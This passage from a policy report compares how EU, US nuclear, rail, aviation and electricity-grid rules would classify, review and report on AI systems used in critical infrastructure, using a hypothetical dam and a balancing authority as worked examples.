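- prepares for an assessment, for example by indexing or searching files.

Providers judge for themselves whether an exemption applies, but the Commission wants them to interpret the conditions narrowly. A system that profiles people (roughly, uses personal data to evaluate them) can never qualify. A module that looks harmless on its own also can't qualify if it is part of a larger system whose combined output materially influences a decision. The Commission explicitly applies this to agentic AI, so a provider can't split a high-risk agent into smaller agents and exempt each one.

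The exemptions seem to have been written for decisions about people, and they make little difference to infrastructure. An AI system that files inspection reports by substation performs a narrow procedural task, but it isn't a safety component, so it doesn't need an exemption. If it ranked the reports by urgency, the Commission would regard that as a value judgement, and the exemption would no longer apply. Similarly, a system that recommends a specific action in a given case does more than prepare for the decision, even if a person makes the decision.

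### A gas-saving optimiser and a dashboard

Suppose a manufacturer sells a household boiler with an AI system that adjusts combustion to save gas. Saving gas is not a safety function, so the system doesn't qualify as a safety component by the purpose route. It qualifies by the failure route if a malfunction could release carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion, and the European Commission gives a nearly identical example. In that case the AI system is high-risk, because EU law on gas appliances is listed in Annex I and requires an outside body to examine the boiler. An AI system that only learns when the family is at home and schedules the heating is not a safety component, because the worst result of a failure is a cold house or a higher bill.

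The answer could change if the manufacturer's design included a separate sensor that reliably cut off the gas before a malfunction of the optimiser became dangerous. The provider could then argue that the optimiser's failure would not endanger anyone. It would need to show this from the boiler's architecture and failure modes, because an "energy-saving" label is not evidence of either.

A gas network operator might use similar software to save energy at a compressor station, where a malfunction could release gas and endanger many more people than a faulty boiler. Under the draft's approach to point 2, this use is optimisation, so the system is not high-risk. Annex I might still cover the software if it were part of a regulated product such as pressure equipment. Otherwise, the software would face less strict rules than the AI in a household boiler.

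The network operator also has a dashboard that displays pressures and forecasts demand but cannot send commands. The European Commission does not consider a purely informational system like this high-risk under its reading of point 2. But if the dashboard were the only thing that alerted staff to dangerous pressure, it would resemble the AI pressure sensor in the Commission's water example, which is high-risk. The operator should therefore find out whether staff would learn of a danger in time without the dashboard.

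### How the four sectors enter the test

Energy falls mainly under point 2, which does not cover oil or hydrogen. It also does not cover AI safety components in the nuclear parts of a nuclear power station, though it may cover those in the electrical parts.

The AI Act covers healthcare mainly through Annex I, since much medical AI is a medical device or part of one. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives robot-assisted surgery as an example. The device's class determines whether an outside body must assess it. Emergency triage has its own entry in Annex III, so the triage tool in the ten hospitals would be high-risk whether or not it had harmed anyone.

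In finance, Annex III covers AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness, and those that assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. These entries protect customers rather than the financial system. An AI system that scores one person's loan application is high-risk, but one that assesses only companies is not, even if it misjudges half of a bank's corporate loans. According to the European Commission, a system that assesses a company for a loan is still not high-risk when it also assesses an owner who personally backs the loan. *The Commission’s New Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), a note by the law firm ADVANT Nctm, adds that the credit entry also excludes systems used only for marketing, for monitoring loans after approval or for detecting fraud.

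The Act exempts military systems, so its high-risk test doesn't apply to an AI system that selects targets, even though such a system can be far more dangerous than a lift door.

### The American test of "high-impact AI"

The US federal government classifies AI by how its output is used. In memorandum M-25-21 (2025), the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, defined AI as high-impact if its output is a "principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. This includes effects on critical infrastructure and human health. AI can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision.

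The memorandum presumes that AI is high-impact when it performs safety-critical functions in infrastructure such as dams and electricity grids, though an agency can find that a particular system doesn't meet the definition. For high-impact AI, agencies must take precautions that include testing before deployment, an impact assessment and continuing monitoring. OMB gave agencies until April 2026 to do this, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive the precautions in particular cases.

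The two tests classify the outage-warning tool differently. The Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency, runs much of the transmission grid in the Pacific Northwest. If its dispatchers switched loads mainly because the tool recommended it, the tool would probably be high-impact under the American test. It is not high-risk under the European draft. The American test accounts better for the influence of advice, because a dispatcher who accepts every recommendation gives the AI a great deal of influence even though the AI controls no switches.

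It is also harder to apply before the tool goes live, because nobody knows yet how much the dispatchers will rely on it. They may rely on it more after a year of good warnings, so an agency would have to look again at how its staff work, while a European provider can classify the tool from its documents and design.

OMB memorandum M-25-21 covers far fewer organizations than the AI Act. It applies to federal agencies' own use of AI, not to private utilities, hospitals or banks, and it excludes AI in national security systems. It is also less durable, because OMB can replace it without a vote in Congress. M-25-21 replaced a memorandum that the Biden administration had issued a year earlier.

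### Objections to the European test

One objection to the European test is that it lets providers influence their own classification. A company that wants to avoid the high-risk requirements has a reason to advertise "smarter dispatch" instead of "protection against overload". However, the European Commission treats a provider's instructions, contracts, technical documents and advertising all as evidence of the system's purpose, so excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service has no effect if the sales brochure promotes them. National market surveillance authorities can also challenge the provider's assessment.

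This is a good reply for products, because the failure route still applies to a provider that hides its system's purpose. It is weaker for infrastructure. If the Commission keeps its list of safety functions as the only basis for classification, a provider that consistently describes its dispatch agent as an optimiser has a decent case that the agent isn't covered, whatever it could do to the grid.

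General-purpose models raise a different problem, since their developers can't list every use. An engineer at a water company might connect such a model to the pumps, a use its developer never mentioned. Under the draft, if a provider presents a system as suitable for all kinds of work and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose includes those uses, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. A company that gives such a system a new purpose that makes it high-risk, as the water company would here, can take on the provider's obligations.

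Somebody is always formally responsible, but developers will probably exclude infrastructure from all their documents, and the responsibility will pass to water companies and hospitals that know much less about the model. With a register of deployments, the authorities would at least know that such uses exist.

The draft itself contains some of the best evidence for the objection that the test is too narrow. One of the Commission's examples is an AI system that forecasts grid imbalances every 15 minutes under a worker's supervision. The Commission accepts that a malfunction could mislead the operator and companies in the electricity market, affect grid stability and disrupt supply. It still concludes that the system is not high-risk, because it sees no direct link between the system and the potential harm. Large blackouts often have several causes, so a test that requires a direct link may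 miss systems that contribute to them.

The Commission argues on grounds of proportionality that the high-risk requirements should cover a limited set of uses and spare most AI systems an unnecessary burden. For example, a utility needs to update its malware detection as attackers change their methods, and heavy requirements on every such tool could leave the utility with older defences. The exclusion for tools used solely for cybersecurity avoids this problem.

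The exclusion has a limit. The Commission's example of a cybersecurity tool for energy networks alerts staff and operates independently of the systems that control the physical grid. A tool that could disconnect a pump's controller when it detected a possible infection would be different, because a false alarm could stop the pump. For household and industrial products, the Commission accepts that a cybersecurity component can be a safety component because its failure can endanger people.

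Although proportionality is a good reason not to impose the full requirements on a demand forecast, it hardly justifies leaving the 15-minute imbalance forecast out of a register.

### When the rules apply

Under the Act's original timetable, the high-risk rules would have applied to Annex III systems from August 2026 and to AI in Annex I products from August 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, partly because the technical standards that providers need to show compliance were delayed. The European standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026, according to the European Parliament research service's updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025). The new dates are fixed and don't depend on the remaining standards, as Legal 500's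 *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes.

The Omnibus also changed the test for products by adding Article 6(1a), which narrows the scope of "safety component" from 2 August 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component*. The draft guidelines predate the Omnibus's adoption, so providers of AI for boilers and lifts should check the Commission's examples against the new article. The Commission must also specify which high-risk systems in products may face lighter requirements, and under what conditions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

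*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the EU also moved its machinery regulation to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. Only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to products in that section, so machinery law will have to contain most of the requirements for an AI system that stops a factory robot.

Legal 500 reports that a high-risk system on the market or in service before the relevant date falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The draft guidelines describe the older rule, under which the cut-off was August 2026, so the Omnibus has added 16 months for infrastructure. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A private utility that puts an AI safety component into service in November 2027 could run it for decades without meeting the high-risk requirements, provided that its design does not change significantly.

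## Tests of significant change borrowed from nuclear power, rail and aviation

Nuclear plants and railways have long had to judge, before anything goes wrong, whether a modification is significant. Aviation is better known for the reports crews file afterwards on events that hurt nobody. All three offer tests that other operators could apply to a new AI system.

At a hypothetical dam, a duty engineer opens the spillway gates during floods and has for years used simple forecasting software for advice on when to open them. The owner now wants to replace the software with an AI system that uses weather radar and river gauges. The engineer would still give the order. No nuclear, rail or aviation rule applies to the dam, but the owner could ask the same questions about its own project.

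### Eight questions for a nuclear plant

Every US nuclear plant has a final safety analysis report, which describes its equipment, its procedures and the analyses showing that both will work when needed. The federal regulation *Changes, tests, and experiments* (10 CFR 50.59) governs departures from that description. It defines a change as a modification, addition or removal that affects a design function, the method of performing or controlling that function, or an evaluation showing that the plant will perform it.

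The plant's operator must obtain a licence amendment from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US nuclear regulator, if the change requires new technical specifications, which are part of the licence. It also needs an amendment if the answer to any of eight questions is yes. Would the change:

1. increase the frequency of an accident evaluated in the report by more than a minimal amount?
2. increase the likelihood of a malfunction of equipment important to safety by more than a minimal amount?
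3. increase the consequences of such an accident by more than a minimal amount?
4. increase the consequences of such a malfunction by more than a minimal amount?
5. create the possibility of a different type of accident from those in the report?
6. create the possibility of a malfunction of equipment important to safety with a different result from those in the report?
7. exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material?
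8. depart from an evaluation method that the report uses for the plant's design bases or safety analyses?

The fifth and sixth questions are the easiest to apply to AI, because they don't require an estimate of how often something will fail. The dam's old software could fail only by warning too late. The AI system might also misread a passing storm and advise the engineer to open every gate on a dry afternoon, when people are fishing downstream. If the dam's safety documents don't cover that failure, the answer is yes.

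Two of the rule's definitions would also close familiar loopholes. "Procedures" include the actions and response times that the safety report assumes for human operators. If the dam's documents assume that an engineer studies the river for 20 minutes before deciding, and the AI system leads engineers to decide in two minutes, the procedure has changed even though a person still makes the decision. "Tests or experiments" include any use of equipment outside its design limits or inconsistent with the report's analyses, so calling the new system a pilot wouldn't exempt it.

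If every answer is no, the nuclear operator can go ahead, but it must explain why in writing. It keeps records of changes to the plant until the licence ends, and at least every 24 months it sends the NRC a brief description of its changes with a summary of each evaluation. The same arrangement would suit many AI deployments that don't justify prior approval but that a regulator might later want to find.

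However, the test works only if there is a safety report to compare the change with. Few hospitals or water companies have a comparable document describing how their staff and software worked before they installed the AI system. The dam's owner might have to write one before it could answer the first question.

### What "more than minimal" means

The nuclear rule doesn't define "minimal". In 1999, NRC staff proposed that an increase in the consequences of an accident would be minimal if it used up no more than 10 percent of the gap between the existing calculated value and the regulatory limit, subject to a further limit in the NRC's review guidelines. If the calculated radiation dose were 5 units and the limit 25, the plant could add up to 2 units. In comments that the NRC published, advisers objected that the figure lacked sufficient justification, although the staff and the industry agreed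 to it. They also asked how the NRC would manage incremental changes. A plant that used its full allowance seven times would use up just over half the original gap.

The best-known numbers for frequency come from a different NRC process. When inspectors find that an operator's lapse has degraded a plant's safety, the NRC estimates how much the lapse added to the core damage frequency, the expected number of times a year that the reactor's core would be damaged. The NRC's *Technical Basis for Significance Determination Process* (2021) explains the method, which sorts findings into four colours.

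| Added core damage frequency per year | Colour | Safety significance |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 10⁻⁶ (one in a million) | Green | Very low |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | White | Low to moderate |
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | Yellow | Substantial |
| More than 10⁻⁴ (one in ten thousand) | Red | High |

These bands grade past lapses. The NRC has a similar guide for proposed changes to a plant's licensing basis, which the MIT OpenCourseWare lecture *Risk-Informed Changes to the Licensing Basis* summarises. An increase in risk of less than 10⁻⁶ a year is very small, one between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ is small, and anything larger falls in a region marked "no changes". Both permitted regions require the cumulative effect to be tracked. As well as the size of the increase, the lecture lists compliance with regulations, safety margins, continued monitoring and "defence in depth" (several layers of protection) as considerations.

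The dam's owner could do the same kind of calculation. Suppose that a dangerous flood arises 0.1 times a year, or once a decade. The old software gives wrong advice in 0.5 percent of these floods and the AI system in 2 percent. The engineer misses 5 percent of the errors. The expected number of wrong gate decisions per year is then:

- with the old software, 0.1 × 0.005 × 0.05 = 2.5 × 10⁻⁵;
- with the AI system, 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 10 × 10⁻⁵.

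The AI system adds 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ wrong decisions a year, or one in about 13,000 years. On the reactor scale, this increase would be yellow. If the engineer misses half the errors, the increase is ten times larger, 7.5 × 10⁻⁴, and would be red. To bring it below 10⁻⁶, the engineer would have to miss fewer than one error in 1,500, which would be hard for anyone on a night shift.

The engineer's attention therefore matters as much as the software's accuracy, and the new system may well affect both. Suppose the AI system is wrong in only 0.2 percent of dangerous floods, but after several good years the engineers trust it so much that they miss half its errors instead of 5 percent. The risk rises to 10 × 10⁻⁵, as in the first example. This is four times the risk with the old software, even though the vendor could truthfully advertise 60 percent fewer errors.

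The NRC's bands can't be applied to the dam unchanged, because they were set for damage to a reactor core, while a wrong gate decision could flood an empty field or a town. A single scale wasn't enough even for reactors, and the NRC's *Basis Document for Large Early Release Frequency (LERF) Significance Determination Process (SDP)* (2002) proposed a separate process for findings that affect the chance of a large early release of radioactive material. The dam's owner would have to specify the outcome it wanted to prevent, and a public authority should decide how often people downstream can be expected to tolerate that outcome.

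American nuclear regulation is moving towards greater use of risk calculations. In July 2026, the NRC proposed letting operators use quantitative risk results to show that an increase is no more than minimal, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). The proposal would also let operators with an acceptable verification programme change some evaluation methods without the NRC review they previously needed. In June 2026, the NRC endorsed an industry method as an alternative to the eight questions, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Issues New Risk-Informed Change Guide*.

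Both steps give more weight to operators' own analyses, so it matters more that the NRC can check them. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency had lost its "very senior, most experienced folks", as reported in FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*.

### Failure rates that nobody has measured

The calculation for the dam used an invented error rate of 2 percent. A real owner would struggle to establish the actual rate. By a common statistical rule of thumb, the system would have to be right in about 600 dangerous floods in a row for the owner to be 95 percent confident that its error rate in such floods was below 0.5 percent. If these floods happened once a decade, that would take 6,000 years.

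The owner could test the system on simulated floods instead, but the result would depend on how realistic the simulations were, and the largest floods have the fewest records. The engineer's miss rate is even harder to measure, because an engineer who knows the flood is an exercise will probably check the advice more carefully than one who has followed it safely for five years.

The NRC is cautious about its own risk models, which have a much better engineering basis than models of AI risk. In a 2021 document, it describes them as approximations and "thinking frameworks" whose assumptions knowledgeable people should accept or challenge. It warns that people who aren't risk analysts tend to use such models as a "black box", and that even experienced senior inspectors need 18 to 24 months of training before they can do independent analyses. A hospital or water company is unlikely to employ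 anyone with that training.

The calculation is still useful because it shows the dam's owner that, whatever the true error rates are, staff training could matter as much as a better model. But a regulator shouldn't make approval depend on small differences in a number that is based largely on the applicant's guesses.

Most cases may not need a calculation. The NRC screens events and conditions at reactors for possible precursors to a serious accident. In the 2013 fiscal year it had 458 candidates, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*. The NRC eliminated 334 of them with checklists about whether safety features still worked and another 72 with the colour scale. Only 17 were precursors. A checklist for AI deployments could similarly screen out billing chatbots before anyone estimated a probability.

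### The rail criteria

EU rail law lets organisations judge whether a change is significant without knowing any failure rates. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013*, the organisation proposing a change first decides whether the change affects safety. If it does, the organisation uses expert judgement to decide, based on six criteria, whether the change is significant.

| Criterion | What the proposer considers | The dam's AI system |
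|---|---|---|
| Consequence of failure | The credible worst case, allowing for safety barriers outside the system | Flooding downstream if the engineer accepts wrong advice |
| Novelty | Whether the change is new to the industry or to the organisation | New to this owner, even if other dams use it |
| Complexity | How complicated the change is | A learned model, radar data and a network link replace a simple formula |
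| Monitoring | Whether anyone can monitor the system throughout its life and intervene | Dangerous floods are so rare that an error could stay hidden for years |
| Reversibility | Whether the organisation can go back to the old system | Easy as long as the old software still runs and engineers practise with it |
| Accumulation of changes | Recent safety-related changes that the proposer judged not significant | Last year the owner cut the night shift from two engineers to one |

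If the change is not significant, the proposer applies its own safety method. If it is significant, the proposer must follow the regulation's full risk assessment process, which an independent body checks. For some significant changes, the national safety authority must also act, for example by issuing a new authorisation for a train.

None of the six criteria requires a probability, so they can be applied even though AI failure rates are seldom known. The dam's owner could work through them in an afternoon. If nobody can tell how often the AI system is wrong, the calculation can't be done, but under the monitoring criterion that lack of information is itself a reason to treat the change as significant.

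The accumulation criterion addresses the problem that the NRC's advisers raised about incremental changes. The smaller night shift and the AI system might each seem insignificant alone, but together they leave one tired person to catch the system's mistakes.

The rail test's main weakness is its reliance on the judgement of the organisation that wants to make the change. The criteria have no scores or weights, so two honest experts could disagree about the dam, and a less honest one could call almost anything routine. The NRC wants its significance process to give the same result when different people use the same inputs, and the rail criteria would often not meet that standard. They also determine only whether a full assessment is necessary, and that assessment may still require failure rates. The rail test is still more useful than a formula for deciding which AI deployments deserve a closer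 look, because people can answer its six questions but can't fill in the formula.

Part 53, a newer set of American nuclear rules, contains similar questions. According to the text on CustomsMobile, a change must not move equipment out of the safety-related class or cause more than a minimal decrease in defence in depth. The second condition would suit AI particularly well. If the dam's AI system both forecast the flood and filtered the gauge alarms that the engineer would use to check the forecast, two layers of protection would depend on one piece of software.

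### Updates and shared models

The nuclear and rail tests both begin when an operator proposes a change. If the dam's AI system runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor could replace the model overnight without the owner proposing anything. The ten hospitals received the March update to the triage tool this way.

The owner could solve part of this problem with a contract that requires a fixed version and notice before any update, then treat each update as a proposed change. It would need a quick way to deal with minor updates, as do the regulators of medical software and bank models. The NRC allows 255 days to determine the significance of an inspection finding, and a vendor might release several versions in that time. The owner could run each version on the same set of past and simulated floods, and do a full review only if the advice changed noticeably or the system gained new data sources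 or more authority to act.

No contract can prevent changes outside the software. Rainfall patterns may shift away from the data on which the vendor trained the model, or the engineers may stop checking its advice. Neither change involves a modification to evaluate, so a review every year or two would be more likely to catch them than any test triggered by an update.

The tests also assess one site at a time. If 200 dams used the same system and each had the extra risk of 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ a year, the expected total would be 0.015 extra wrong decisions a year, or one every 67 years. Each owner would consider only its own dam, where the rate is one every 13,000 years, and might reasonably call the risk small.

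A single storm could also cause the model to make the same wrong decision at six dams on one river, so that they all release water at once. The NRC's guide for changes to a plant's licensing basis includes a check that the change preserves defences against common-cause failures, in which one fault disables several things. Only the vendor or a national authority could make that check for the 200 dams, because the owners may not know who else uses the system.

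### Aviation's reports of events without harm

Every test of a proposed change involves a prediction, and some predictions will be wrong. Aviation has the most admired system for finding out.

International rules under the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, distinguish accidents from serious incidents. In an accident, someone dies or is seriously injured, or the aircraft goes missing or has major damage. A serious incident is an event in which there was a high probability of an accident. EU law uses the broader term "occurrence", which covers accidents, serious incidents and any other safety-related event that endangers an aircraft or people, or could if nobody corrected it.

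Wrong advice at the dam that led to a flood and drowned someone would correspond to an accident. If the engineer noticed the error minutes before the water reached a campsite, it would be closer to a serious incident. Wrong advice that the engineer rejected immediately could still be an occurrence, though the AI Incident Database would probably exclude it. The aviation approach is better for learning about AI, since a check that catches an error today may miss the same error next month. Putting the system into service doesn't fit any of the three classes.

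Safety incidents that cause no harm are much more common than those that do. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), which reviews reporting in nine American industries, cites a hospital study in which 82 percent of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1 percent caused major harm. An organisation that recorded only incidents with major harm would have had very few to learn from.

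But people have to be willing to report their own mistakes. In the United States, pilots, air traffic controllers and others can send voluntary reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, handed the system to NASA, which has no power to punish the people who report. NASA removes identifying details and, with some exceptions, the FAA can't use the reports for enforcement. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975.

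The protections weren't enough to make a copy of the system succeed on American railways. NASA also runs the confidential reporting system for rail, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part, and some later withdrew because they thought it was ineffective.

Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more cooperative than the railways. Developers compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical information. They also have almost no unions, which help to run some of the FAA's other programmes. A close relationship with a regulator could lead to regulatory capture, where the regulator starts to serve the industry. These are strong reasons to expect little from voluntary reports by developers, but weaker reasons to expect little from the people who use AI in infrastructure. Dam engineers and grid dispatchers belong to established professions and have a clear interest in knowing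 when a colleague's system gave dangerous advice.

### What AI proposals have borrowed

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) concludes that no single reporting channel is enough. It proposes mandatory reports by organisations, voluntary reports by people and groups outside the mandate, and reports by members of the public, all under minimum federal standards. It also proposes an independent agency to investigate major AI incidents, much as the National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes.

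One argument for mandatory reporting relies partly on hospital data. New York's mandatory system recorded 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003, while a national voluntary system received 176 reports from the state over a similar period. The gap probably overstates the effect of the mandate, because the voluntary system collected "sentinel events", which involve death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm, and the New York figure seems to cover a wider range.

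They also point out that the US road safety regulator investigated 42 crashes that probably involved driver assistance between 2016 and 2021, then recorded 522 crashes in less than two years after it made reporting mandatory. The first figure is for investigations and the second is for reports, so comparing them doesn't show how many crashes the regulator had previously missed.

Wei and Heim focus more on how the parts of a reporting system fit together. They argue that one system can rarely serve both learning and accountability, because people who expect a fine are less likely to volunteer information, and suggest that a country may need separate systems. They also distinguish incidents from "issues", which are hazardous conditions that have not yet led to an event, and note that nuclear power and civil aerospace appear to accept reports of both. Under that approach, the dam's engineers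 could report before any flood that the AI system ignores a faulty gauge.

The proposal closest to the nuclear model is in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) by Alejandro Ortega of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. The provider of a frontier AI system (one of the most capable general-purpose systems) would have to write a "national security case" before releasing it to the public, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system doesn't pose unacceptable risks such as helping novices to attack the power grid. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in the case. The provider would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours, and the agency could investigate the cause and require better safeguards.

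Nuclear operators already report failures of safety systems even when no accident follows. In 2024, one told the NRC that a plant's secondary containment, which helps to keep radiation in if the core melts down, had not worked for eight hours. There was no sign of a meltdown, but the report was still useful because the plant had lost a layer of protection it was supposed to have.

Ortega objects to the OECD's hazard definition because an incident team may not be able to tell quickly whether an event "could plausibly" lead to serious harm. Checking an event against a written claim is easier. His proposal covers only national security threats from frontier systems, so it would not apply to the dam's forecasting model, but the same method could be used there. The owner could claim, for example, that the system never uses gauge data more than an hour old and that the engineer always has ten minutes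 to overrule it. If the data link failed for three hours in dry weather and the system kept using the old data, the first claim would be false. A shift supervisor could see that without estimating the probability of a flood.

Ortega acknowledges that providers would have an incentive to make as few claims as possible, since each one creates more to report. He suggests that the agency could review cases before deployment and insist on certain broad claims. He does not specify how much evidence it takes to "weaken" a claim. For infrastructure, it is also unclear who should write the case, because the vendor knows the model but only the owner knows how long the gates take to open and how many people work the night shift.

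A safety case written by both the vendor and the owner would also provide the baseline that the nuclear test requires and most AI deployments lack. If the vendor's next version needed fresh gauge data every five minutes, the owner could see from the case's claim about hour-old data that the update was more than routine.

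## Thresholds in energy

The electricity industry already uses numerical thresholds, so a grid operator assessing a new AI tool doesn't have to rely only on general judgements about significance. In the United States, some thresholds are based on what could happen if a system failed, and they determine how carefully a utility must protect it. Others are based on what has happened, measured in megawatts, customers and minutes, and determine whether the utility must report it. An AI controller may need strict protection from its first day even if it never causes a reportable outage, and a forecasting tool that needs no special protection could still contribute to one.

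A hypothetical balancing authority, an organisation that keeps electricity supply and demand equal across a region, has 4,000 megawatts (MW) of power plants and uses three AI tools. One forecasts the next day's demand, one recommends which lines to switch when the grid is under strain, and one switches lines by itself.

### The 15-minute test

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them for the United States. Utilities use one of these standards, CIP-002, to sort their computer systems by importance. The standard covers equipment whose loss, degradation or misuse would harm the grid within 15 minutes of "its required operation, misoperation, or non-operation" (Federal Register, 2013).

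A utility can't exclude a system just because it has a backup. NERC's *CIP-002-8* (2024), a draft of the standard's next version, explains that redundancy doesn't remove a cybersecurity weakness, since an attacker who can break into one system may be able to break into its backup. Redundancy doesn't remove AI errors either, because two copies of a model will make the same mistake.

Systems that pass the 15-minute test fall into three categories, according to the equipment they serve.

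| Impact | Examples |
|---|---|
| High | Systems at the control centres of reliability coordinators, which oversee wide areas of the grid, and of balancing authorities with at least 3,000 MW of generation in one interconnection |
| Medium | Shared systems that could affect at least 1,500 MW at one power plant; systems for transmission equipment at 500 kilovolts (kV) or more; automatic schemes that can cut off at least 300 MW of demand without an operator |
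| Low | Systems at other control centres, substations and power plants that the standard covers |

The category can change without any change to the AI. Utilities currently follow version 5.1a, under which a transmission operator's control centre is medium impact if it isn't high. On 19 March 2026, FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) approved version 7, and in a separate order FERC (2026) approved version 8, which will replace version 7 as soon as it takes effect. The revised standards take effect on 1 July 2028, according to ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter August 2026* (2026), though utilities may adopt them early.

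Version 8 assigns points to each line that a transmission control centre operates, such as 250 for a line between 100 and 199 kV and 700 for one between 200 and 299 kV. A total above 6,000 makes the centre medium impact. A centre with twenty 138-kV lines scores 5,000, so unless another criterion applies, an AI tool there would drop from medium to low impact in 2028 even if the software stayed the same.

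CIP-002 is also a cybersecurity standard, which limits its value for AI. A high or medium rating brings requirements on staff training, access, recovery plans, configuration changes and suppliers. These make it harder for an attacker to tamper with a switching tool, but they don't require anyone to check whether the tool's advice is good. The standard wouldn't produce a complete register either, because utilities don't have to list their low-impact systems individually.

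FERC's order on version 7 and its companion standards contains a more promising model for AI. NERC had proposed to excuse utilities from certain requirements if their equipment, such as a sealed "black box" device, could not meet them. Utilities would choose equally effective alternatives themselves. FERC worried that this would remove meaningful oversight. It did not insist on prior approval, but it told NERC to set clear criteria, make utilities report their use of the exception and send FERC anonymised totals every year. Under a similar rule for AI tools, regulators would learn how common the tools were without delaying each one.

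### Megawatts, customers and minutes

American utilities report serious disturbances on form DOE-417. The instructions in the U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE-417 Electric Emergency Incident and Disturbance Report*, valid until 31 May 2027, contain 27 criteria. The main numerical criteria are below. "Firm" demand is demand that the utility has committed to serve.

| Deadline | Events that trigger a report |
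|---|---|
| One hour | Uncontrolled loss of at least 300 MW of firm demand for more than 15 minutes; shedding of at least 100 MW of firm demand under an emergency policy; a system-wide voltage reduction of at least 3 percent |
| Six hours | More than 50,000 customers without power for at least an hour |
| 24 hours after recognition or the end of the next business day, whichever is later | Uncontrolled loss of at least 200 MW of firm demand for at least 15 minutes, at an organisation whose peak demand the previous year was no more than 3,000 MW; loss within one minute of at least 2,000 MW of generation in the eastern or western grid, or 1,400 MW in the Texas grid; at least 30 minutes with no ability to monitor or control the grid from a staffed control centre |

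A final report is due within 72 hours of the incident unless the utility has provided an interim update. The 15 minutes in this table measure how long customers lose power, while the 15 minutes in CIP-002 measure how soon a failure would affect the grid.

None of the 27 criteria mentions AI. Utilities must report a large blackout whatever its cause, but smaller AI errors can go unreported. Suppose the balancing authority's controller wrongly disconnects 150 MW of demand, and 40,000 customers lose power for 50 minutes. The loss is below the 300 MW threshold, too few customers are affected, and nobody invoked an emergency policy. The form also has criteria for cyber events, but the instructions describe these as attacks, so a controller's error probably doesn't count. If a dispatcher had deliberately cut off the same 150 MW in an emergency, the utility would have had to report it within an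 hour.

The form covers some events that cause no harm. A utility must report an attempt to break into a high- or medium-impact system by the end of the next day after identifying it, even if the attempt failed. The form has no equivalent requirement for a dangerous AI command that a dispatcher cancelled in time.

The Department of Energy could add a criterion for AI. According to the American Public Power Association, the latest changes include a new criterion for an uncontrolled loss of 500 MW or more, lasting over 30 minutes, from inverter-based resources such as solar farms and batteries at a common connection point. The department was evidently willing to add a criterion for a particular technology when the older ones weren't enough.

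### The suppliers' bright line

Neither CIP-002 nor DOE-417 specifies how much an AI system may do without human involvement. *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), a briefing from a group of companies that make industrial control systems, proposes an answer. The briefing supports research by Tim Roxey, formerly NERC's chief security officer. The International Society of Automation (ISA) hosted the group but hasn't adopted its criteria as an official position.

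The group's "bright-line criteria" depend on the type of AI and the importance of the system it controls.

| Importance of the controlled system | Generative AI | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Highest: "safety-related" nuclear equipment, CIP-002 high impact | May guide the operator, who makes every decision | May act alone |
| Middle: nuclear equipment "important to safety", CIP-002 medium impact | May propose specific actions, and the operator chooses | May act alone |
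| Lowest: the rest of a nuclear plant, CIP-002 low impact | May take limited actions alone | May act alone |

The group sets its threshold between the top two rows of the table. But under the table's rules, generative AI may not act alone in the middle row either, so its practical threshold is one row lower.

The argument for treating deterministic and generative AI differently is that engineers can establish by testing how a deterministic system will behave, because the same input always produces the same output. A generative model may answer the same question differently each time. The suppliers consider that variability unacceptable in a system that could black out a region, and want a person (the "command broker") to make the final decision.

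That is a sound reason to keep a chatbot from controlling circuit breakers, but a weak reason to let machine learning act alone, because a deterministic model can make the same error every time. The group also notes that a machine-learning algorithm can keep adjusting as it operates, in which case earlier tests may no longer reflect its behavior. Under these criteria, the Xinchang agent, which uses reinforcement learning, could switch lines by itself even in the most critical control room.

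The nuclear evidence in the briefing is also weak. The group describes how plants replaced old circuit boards with small computers that ran similar safety functions, then calls the results "machine-learning sensor networks". Conventional software that shuts down a reactor at a fixed temperature isn't good evidence about a model that has learned from data. Elsewhere, the group recommends restricting AI that affects balancing or reliability coordination, with no exception for machine learning, which is hard to reconcile with the table.

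The group's account of older digital equipment includes a better safeguard. Engineers surrounded complicated control devices with a simple logic device that they could test completely. The balancing authority could likewise put a small, fixed program around its switching controller to block any command that would overload a line or cut off a hospital, whatever kind of AI issued it.

### Advisory and closed-loop use

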